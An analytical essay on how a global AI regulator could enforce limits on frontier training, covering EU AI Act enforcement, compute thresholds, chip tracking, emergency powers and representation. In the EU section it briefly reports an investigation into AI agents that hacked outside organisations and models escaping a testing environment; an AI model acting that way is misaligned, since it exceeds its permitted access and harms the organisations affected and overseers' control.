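In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from doing so and share the benefits. It resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for atomic energy, because an outsider's large training run would be a violation whatever its purpose. The consortium would also have its own staff and computers, so a member could not stop its research just by failing to pass a law.

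A member could still tolerate an unsafe rival project on its territory, and the consortium would have no way to close it just by running a safe project of its own. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis left open how governments would enforce the ban, including what would happen to a member that refused to enforce it. If that member were a great power, the others would face the choice that Baruch and Acheson argued over in 1946.

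### How the European Union regulates developers

The European Union already has direct authority over developers of general-purpose AI models. Its AI Act requires them to document their models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission enforces these duties itself, through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act.

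The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could face a fine of up to 600 million euros.

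The EU collects fines much as the Coal and Steel Community did. Local officers enforce them, and a member government cannot block them by having its legislature do nothing.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the riskiest models received extra questions and that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. His firm represents developers in Europe, so he knows the process first-hand but also has a commercial reason to stress how demanding it is. In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

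That investigation has already raised doubts, reported by Euronews, about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The doubts probably arise because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. For the same reason, the Commission has no clear power to stop a training run. Its authority is clearer once a company wants to sell the resulting model in Europe. The Act also exempts military and national security uses.

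The Commission had only 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Like the early American union, it can act directly on the people it regulates, but it may not be able to check on many of them at once.

The EU's leverage over American companies comes from its market. A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU, and the Commission can collect penalties from the developer's European assets. It could not easily collect them in California, because American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' public penalties. A developer that earns a lot in Europe has good reason to comply, and may find it simplest to follow European rules everywhere. Scholars call this the "Brussels Effect". But a developer can keep a model out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with a new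 model that handles images as well as text, because of uncertainty over European rules. European customers then go without the model, while the developer continues to train and sell it elsewhere.

Companies' home governments can also oppose a regulator's rules. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. The EU can resist such pressure better than most because its market is huge. A global body without a market of its own would depend on its members to resist that pressure.

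### An order to stop a training run

Suppose a company is three weeks into a training run that will last several months, and a global AI body decides that the model is becoming dangerous and wants the company to stop within 24 hours. This is harder than collecting New York's 90,000 dollars because of the timing. A tax is still useful if it arrives two years late, with interest, but an order to stop does little once the run is over, because the developer then has the model and can copy it. A dispute that took six years, as the one with the Turin steel firm did, would end long after the training run.

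Under a rule addressed to governments, the body would notify the company's home government. That government would need a law that let it stop the run and a regulator willing to use that law. A court might hear the company's objections before officers went to the data centre. Under a direct rule, the body would order the company, its executives and the data centre's operator to stop. If they carried on, they would be breaking the law, and the body could fine them or tell suppliers to cut them off.

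In a cooperative country, both methods would probably work. The government might be faster than the body, since its police know the site and the company is used to dealing with the national regulator. Direct rule would help if the legislature had not yet passed the law it had promised.

In a passive country, the government neither defends the company nor acts against it, perhaps because its regulator is weak or it doesn't want to lose the investment. The rule addressed to governments then fails as a requisition does. The body could take away the country's certificate, but the run might finish before the loss of trade had any effect. Under a direct rule, the company would be breaking the law whatever its government did. Executives who travel, keep money abroad or need more foreign chips would have strong reasons to stop.

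If they refused, someone would still have to turn the machines off. The body would need its own inspectors with the power to do so, or a treaty that required local courts to enforce its orders, as European courts enforce the Commission's fines. With such a treaty, a government could no longer protect the run by doing nothing and would have to block its own judges. Hamilton's distinction between passive non-compliance and open resistance fits this case better than it fits the others.

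A government protecting its company might repay the company's fines, turn inspectors away at the border and forbid the company to obey. Direct rule would have forced the government to resist openly, giving other countries a clear warning. The body could also target the company's foreign assets and sales without punishing the rest of the country. But the government could cover the company's losses, as European governments did for their steelmakers in the early 1980s. Cutting off new chips would do little to hinder a training run that already had all it needed. If the company could hold out until the run ended, the other countries would have to accept the result or use force.

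If the government ran the project itself, there would be no separate company to fine or cut off. The body could address its order to the officials in charge, but it would have no better way to enforce it than the International Criminal Court has to arrest Putin. Scher and colleagues propose that other countries offer asylum to officials who report violations and to their families. This could help the body discover a secret run, but it would not stop one.

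| Who is training the model | Rule addressed to governments | Direct rule | When force comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm in a cooperative country | Works if the country has the law it needs | Works without a new national law | Only ordinary policing |
| A firm in a passive country | Fails, or works too late | Helps most, through local courts or foreign suppliers | Seldom, unless the government starts to resist |
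| A firm that its country protects | Depends on trade penalties against the country | Also allows penalties aimed at the firm | If the firm can finish without foreign help |
| A government | Depends on trade penalties or an agreement | Adds little except protection for informants | If those penalties or agreements fail |

### Few developers and traceable chips

The AI industry is in some ways better suited to direct rules than most activities, because there are few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to building the most advanced models. A global AI body might need to track only a few dozen companies and their largest data centres, which would make its job more like collecting import duties than taxing farmers.

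Advanced training also needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The body could therefore ask suppliers who bought the chips instead of relying on governments' reports. If a company ignored an order and its government did nothing, the suppliers could stop its next project by refusing to sell it chips.

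AI compute is concentrated in two countries. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the AI supercomputers in their data in March 2025, and China about 15 per cent. Companies owned about 80 per cent of the total, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The figures are rough because the data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power, and secret or military systems are the most likely to be missing.

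The large private share favors direct rules, because most of this compute belongs to companies that have sales and reputations to lose. But if three-quarters of the compute is in the United States, a body that the American government does not accept has little authority over the activity it was created to control. Other countries could deny American companies their markets, and Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory deny them new chips and chipmaking machines. However, these measures could not quickly stop a run that uses chips already in America, and Taiwan relies heavily on American support for its security.

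Concentration could also fade as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the level at which their draft requires permission. To deal with this, they would restrict AI research as well as training and let the technical body lower the limits. Research needs far fewer chips than training, and the restrictions would reach many more people than the few companies that train the largest models.

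A country can escape pressure on its suppliers by making its own chips. In China, Huawei already designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them, and foreign export controls have given the country a strong reason to expand both. A ban might still slow its developers for years, but each new domestic factory weakens the next ban. A government can also weaken a ban by buying a large reserve of chips before it breaks the rules.

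### Two powers that nobody can police

Even with direct authority over individual developers, a global AI body would be another of Madison's cobwebs, able to restrain weak states but not strong ones. If the United States and China supported it, they could probably make almost every other country comply by withholding chips, closing their markets or, as a last resort, using force. But if either refused to obey, no coalition could send troops into its data centres without risking nuclear war.

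The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues reflects the balance of power by giving the United States and China a veto each. If the technical body ordered a pause in a Chinese training run and China refused, China could stop the Executive Council from finding a violation, because the Council acts by consensus. The United States could then impose sanctions, take Protective Actions or abandon the treaty. China would have the same choices if the United States refused an order. Between its two leading members, the body would again be a league, in which each ultimately relied on its own strength.

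Scher and colleagues mention that the two countries might escape the problem by installing switches in each other's chip clusters that would let either permanently shut down the other's. A switch could stop a run without an invasion and without waiting for a judge, so it would add a third kind of coercion to Hamilton's two.

But the switch would have to be in place before the dispute began. A government could disable it, or use domestically made chips that never had one. Each side would also worry that the other might use it in a crisis unrelated to AI safety, for instance to cripple an economy that depended on those clusters. A switch that only paused the chips would be easier to accept, but both governments would still have to trust that they had found all the clusters.

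So limits on the two leading powers depend on both wanting them. A fixed ceiling on training would be more likely to last than orders that a council can issue whenever it sees a new danger, because a ceiling is closer to the fixed treaty terms that Hamilton thought independent nations might keep. It would hold best if each government feared its own dangerous project as much as its rival's. Scher and colleagues hope that leaders will come to see superintelligence as the kind of common enemy that Niebuhr thought could unite peoples. They acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to stop, and Trump's speech at the UN the following September gave little sign that his government had changed its mind.

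## Whether a global AI body would become a general government

If the United States and China accepted a global AI body that regulated developers directly, it would need at least the powers to define what its rules cover, register chips, inspect sites, decide cases, raise revenue and compel obedience. It could rely on national institutions for most of these, as the Coal and Steel Community relied on local officers to collect its fines. This would keep the body small but give governments more chances to defeat a rule by doing nothing.

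### What each power would reach

Defining what the rules cover is the broadest power and the hardest to leave to individual countries, because developers could move to whichever country had the loosest definition. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft treaty's definition of AI may be too broad, and say it should not cover harmless software such as spellcheckers. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that no clear line divides AI from other software, so an AI regulator might end up covering most software and hardware. The draft treaty partly avoids this problem by counting chips and operations. But developers who trained models under supervision could use only techniques on an approved list, so the technical body would control their methods as well as the size of their models.

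Governments could handle much of chip registration, since they already have customs officers and can demand sales records. Under the draft, each would have 120 days to submit a register of its large clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and would update it every 90 days. But a government could hide chips by leaving them off the register. The draft also goes beyond registration to control over the chip industry, because the technical body would have to approve transfers of chips, and the United States and China could together limit how many the world made each year.

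National regulators could inspect data centres too. Scher and colleagues point out that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. But China would not rely on American inspectors to report on American companies, or the reverse, so the draft provides for inspectors from both countries. The technical body's staff would also have supervised access to the data used in any training run that needs permission, and that data might include health or banking records.

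National courts could decide whether a company had broken the rules, though a court might favour a company from its own country, and courts in different countries would disagree. An international court would be more consistent, but it would also rule on how far the body's powers extended, as Madison's federal tribunal did. Only governments could use the draft's dispute procedure, so a company that lost its permission to train would have to persuade its government to complain.

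The draft funds the body through contributions from the members of its Executive Council. These are requisitions, and the United States or China could cripple the body by withholding its share. A fee on new AI chips, collected from a handful of suppliers, would avoid this. If chip sales came to 300 billion dollars a year, a fee of 0.1 per cent would raise 300 million dollars, well above the budget of the International Criminal Court. But the income would grow with the industry whether or not the body needed it, and the body could spend the surplus on new kinds of work.

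The body could leave fines and arrests to national courts and police, but this would fail if a government decided to protect its developer. The draft would also let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify that they were complying. This power would extend well beyond training runs, since the same chips might run services for hospitals and banks.

### When less compute is enough

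As training becomes more efficient, the body would have to keep lowering its compute limit to block models of the same capability. Barnett (2026) acknowledges this weakness in *The Closing Window*, although he supports the plan. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and helped write the draft treaty.

Suppose the limit starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After five years the requirement has fallen 243-fold (3⁵), so the limit must drop to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues used the threefold rate, but newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess for all stages of training was tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lay between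 twofold and fiftyfold.

The table applies these rates for five years. Its last column shows how long 16 H100 chips, the largest group that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, would take to reach the new limit at half their peak speed.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after five years (FLOP) | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 12.5 years |
| Threefold | 4.1 × 10²³ | 20 months |
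| Sixfold | 1.3 × 10²² | 19 days |
| Tenfold | 10²¹ | 35 hours |
| Fiftyfold | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 40 seconds |

Chips also get cheaper, by a factor of about 1.3 a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). With both trends together, a training run that costs 100 million dollars today would in five years cost about 110,000 dollars at the threefold rate, which a small firm could afford, or about 270 dollars at the tenfold rate, which almost anyone could afford. Hanson makes a similar argument from the falling price of using AI, but the relevant cost for a limit on training is the cost of training.

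These projections are shaky. The result in the fiftyfold row is so implausible that such a rate probably could not last for five years at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so hobbyists may gain less than the averages imply. Ho thinks much of the progress may come from better data, some of it produced by other models. A ban on larger models would cut off one source of such data. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers also need compute to test new methods, so a cap on compute might slow the fall.

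Other evidence points the opposite way. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its high figure by weighting levels of capability subjectively, so it deserves less trust than the others. A more serious problem is that developers can improve a model without a large training run. Adjusting an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in its original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Users can also make a model more capable by letting it run for longer.

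Even if a global AI body never lowered its compute limit, it would have more models to oversee each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 would exceed 10²⁵. The same few companies might train most of them, so this growth would require more inspectors but not necessarily new powers over more people.

Instead of lowering its limit, the body could restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as the draft treaty does. The ban would also cover funding, publishing and teaching such research. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and the technical body could monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute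 to such research, and estimate that about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences.

A body that wants to hold capabilities down must therefore regulate either smaller computers or university research. Scher and colleagues prefer to restrict research because they doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Barnett mentions a further step, enlisting internet providers to look for signs of training spread across many small clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which examines the technical side of enforcement, excludes consumer graphics chips, although a falling threshold would eventually cover them.

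### When most work uses AI

As AI use spreads, a power over AI could also become a power over the economy, even if the rules stay the same. In August 2026, 44 per cent of employed people in a European Central Bank survey used AI at work at least weekly, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. American figures are similar, but *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that generative AI accounted for only 6.3 per cent of working hours in May. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 69 per cent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives had seen no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

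On these figures, a body that controlled AI would not yet control the economy, but some people already depend heavily on AI. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 9 per cent of American workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and that this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

As more firms depend on new models, more people will have a reason to lobby whoever approves them. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, which uses public schools as an example and a Californian bill as a template, argues that a regulator of models will almost certainly end up blocking or hindering many useful applications. Suppose a new model could teach reading well enough to replace some teachers. A teachers' union could ask the global body to reject the model on safety grounds, and the body would then be making education policy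 even though its treaty never mentioned schools. The Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing* notes that the United States has never had a regulator for general-purpose technologies such as software or computers.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which favours domestic regulation, questions whether anyone could police global limits on AI without watching every use of it. This worry applies more to rules about use than to rules about training, because inspectors enforcing a limit on training need to know what large data centres are doing, not what an office worker asks a chatbot.

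The difference lasts only while nobody has trained a model too dangerous to use. Barnett says that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a dangerous model existed, the body would have to watch small clusters as well, and it could probably never confirm that every copy had been deleted. A body that started after such a model existed would therefore need much wider powers than one that started before.

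Dependence on AI could also weaken the body. Barnett lists it among the ways governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, since voters who rely on a technology may not let anyone restrict it. Because the public may favor either a stronger body or a weaker one, the spread of AI is a weaker reason to expect the body to grow than the falling cost of training.

### Powers kept after an emergency

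International organisations sometimes gain authority suddenly. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, calls these gains "authority leaps" and distinguishes them from gradual mission creep. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, the UN Security Council ordered every country to criminalise support for terrorism. Vabulas (2020), in *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, a review of his book on the subject, says the Council assumed the role of a global legislator.

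During the SARS outbreak of 2003, the World Health Organization took emergency measures that went beyond its existing authority, and its members later made many of the new powers permanent. After the swine flu pandemic of 2009, the members restricted its authority because many people thought it had overreacted. E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers* calls this a "rollback". Emergency powers can therefore shrink again, but Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen warn in *WHO decides on the exception?* of an "emergency trap", in which having such powers makes it easier to declare the next emergency.

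An AI body might be harder to roll back than the WHO, whose critics could point to a pandemic that had turned out milder than expected. If a global AI body stopped a training run, nobody would see what the model could have done, so critics who called the decision a false alarm would struggle to disprove supporters' claims that it had prevented a disaster.

The draft treaty limits emergency changes. The head of the technical body could immediately lower the training limits, reduce the permitted size of unmonitored clusters or widen the research ban, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Either the United States or China could block approval, which is a good safeguard against permanent powers. It gives less protection to a company that has to stop work for those 30 days, and the clause doesn't forbid making the same change again.

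### Whether design could keep it narrow

Supporters of a narrow body can point out that there are few chip suppliers and large data centres. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find any data centre with about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent. Private owners could keep their chips, and most people would never deal with an inspector. This protects people's ordinary use of AI quite well, but not if the thresholds for regulation fall. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be very difficult to find, and the body would need more intrusive methods to find them.

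A treaty could also list the body's powers. The list would work best if it named things rather than purposes. A judge can tell whether a cluster has more than 16 H100s much more easily than whether a project would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), the draft's phrase for work that members must not permit. Brutus made the same complaint about powers defined by the aim of defence. *International AI Institutions* says that designers have yet to settle how to update such a body's mandate as AI changes.

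The treaty could set a floor, forbidding the body to regulate anyone with fewer than 16 H100s and requiring every member to ratify any change to it. As training became cheaper, the body would then become less effective instead of more intrusive. The floor would also hold in an emergency, provided that the head of the technical body could not lower it alone.

Courts could enforce the list and the floor if companies and individuals could sue. They would be most useful after an emergency, when judges have time to examine the evidence and can order compensation. During an emergency, judges would probably defer to the body's experts, who would know more about the model than anyone else outside the company.

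Expiry dates would help limit emergency powers because supporters would have to win a new vote to keep them. An expiry date for the whole treaty would be riskier, because every developer would know when to have its next training run ready. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades.

The body would not need its own army. The UN Charter expected members to put armed forces at the Security Council's disposal by special agreement, but *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that no country has ever concluded one. The body would not need a general tax either, since a small fee on chips could pay for inspectors. Without soldiers or much money, it could not govern a country. But it could regulate a great deal, because companies bear most of the cost of obeying rules, and the American and Chinese governments would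 put their power behind it whenever they agreed.

National courts could provide another check if they enforced the body's orders and could refuse those that went beyond the treaty. Germany's constitutional court claimed this right in 2020, when it ruled that the European Central Bank and the EU's top court had exceeded their powers over a bond-buying programme. The bank then gave further reasons for the programme, which continued. A court under political control could use the same right to protect a national developer, so this check would weaken the body most in the countries that supported it least.

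Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse their proposed treaty's monitoring of chips and researchers, but they argue that having no treaty would be worse because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is strong if superintelligence is near and whoever builds it can control it. Someone who doubts either point has more reason to worry about the power the treaty gives to two governments.

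### Who would be represented

The decision in 1787 to apply federal law directly to individuals reopened the question of representation, and the same decision would reopen it for a global AI body. If every government had one vote, Malta would have as much say as India. If votes followed population, India and China would have more than a third of them and the United States about 4 per cent, although it has most of the world's AI compute. The draft treaty lets the two leading AI powers make the decisions and admit others. A developer in Brazil would have to obey limits that Brazil's government had little part in setting.

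Madison told Jefferson that the states would be safe because the union's authority would be "derived entirely from the subordinate authorities". A council of governments would give governments similar protection from a global AI body, but it would not protect a researcher whom both the body and his own government wanted to silence.

*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) holds that rightful authority must come from the people subject to it, and that AI needs institutions that represent the people it affects. An elected world assembly would come closest to that standard. Governments without free elections would almost certainly reject one, because it would give their citizens a vote abroad that they lack at home. These governments might accept an assembly of delegates from national legislatures, like the Coal and Steel Community's. China could then send members of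 its National People's Congress, but they would be a second set of representatives for the Chinese government.

The body could also offer rights, such as a hearing and an appeal to independent judges, instead of votes. Under many of its investment treaties, China already lets foreign investors, but not its own citizens, bring claims against it before international arbitrators. Such rights might be enough for a few dozen large companies, which have lawyers and can talk to ministers, but they would not be enough for millions of people with ordinary computers. The further the body's rules reached, the more it would need elected representatives, and the less some of its most important members could accept the body.

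### Writers who look back to 1787

Several people have applied the American founding to AI, mostly to argue for a cause. *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, by Guerreschi and Savio, two campaigners for global AI governance, proposes a process modelled on the meeting of five states that called for the Philadelphia convention. As few as seven countries would start the process and attract others, then hold an assembly for AI and digital communications. Its charter would take effect once 65 per cent of the participating countries had ratified it. The United States and China could join at any time, perhaps with somewhat more votes than the rest. Guerreschi and Savio say that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called the Philadelphia convention a "platonic ideal" for such a process.

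The comparison omits an important difference. The Constitution took effect with nine states, but the union needed Virginia and New York, and both soon ratified. A charter without the United States and China would cover few of the developers that matter. The plan also shows how quickly a mandate can widen. Guerreschi and Savio want the organisation to commit to universal literacy, primary education and internet access within a few years, and to serve as a model for governing other matters. They do propose safeguards, including citizens' assemblies and regular revision of the charter.

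Frazier, in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, uses the same history to argue that Congress should regulate the development of frontier AI, leaving states to regulate how people use it within their borders. The same division would be sensible for a global body and would keep schools and hospitals under national control. But Frazier also argues that people should not have to live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote for. He aims this at California, but it is an even stronger objection to a world regulator, because Americans at least share a Congress.

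A short forum post, *Does AI governance needs a "Federalist papers" debate?* (2025), focuses more on the Constitution's opponents. It credits them with helping to produce a better government with limited powers, and asks whether anyone is designing an AI institution that would reassure people who fear totalitarianism. Its history is a little generous to the Anti-Federalists, who helped bring about the Bill of Rights but failed to get the limit on direct taxes that many of them wanted.

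### Strong enough and still narrow

A body that could not reach developers without their governments' help would repeat the Confederation's failure, while one that could reach everyone able to build a dangerous model might eventually have to supervise most computers. A body with powers between these extremes would be enough for now. It could register large clusters, inspect them, order a training run to stop, and fine companies through local courts, and a small fee on chips would fund it. Like any other design, it could not force the United States or China to obey. It would not be a general government, because it would have no say over schools, crime or ordinary taxes, and most people would notice it less than they notice aviation regulators.

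A global AI body would probably not stay both effective and narrow for long. In about five and a half years at the threefold rate, or about two and a half at the tenfold rate, 16 H100s could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with a year of training. A cap that slowed research might lengthen these periods, perhaps by a lot, but nobody has tried one.

This problem comes mainly from holding capabilities down, not from direct rule. If governments agreed to a limit and enforced it themselves, their own police would have to look for the same small clusters. Direct rule would make it harder for a country to refuse. A country in a league could quietly stop making searches it found intolerable, but under a direct regulator with a falling limit and no floor, it would have to resist openly or leave.

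The members would therefore have to decide at the start whether the treaty should set a floor below which the limit cannot fall, so that it never reaches ordinary computers. With a floor, the body would stay narrow and eventually stop working, but governments would have a few years to find other ways of making AI safe. Without one, the body might work for longer, but its inspectors would end up in laboratories, universities and perhaps homes. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone will find it easier to accept a treaty without a floor, and Scher and colleagues already accept part of this intrusion by restricting research. The floor is the better choice for anyone less certain of the danger, because governments could agree to lower it later, but Brutus was right that people with power seldom give it back.
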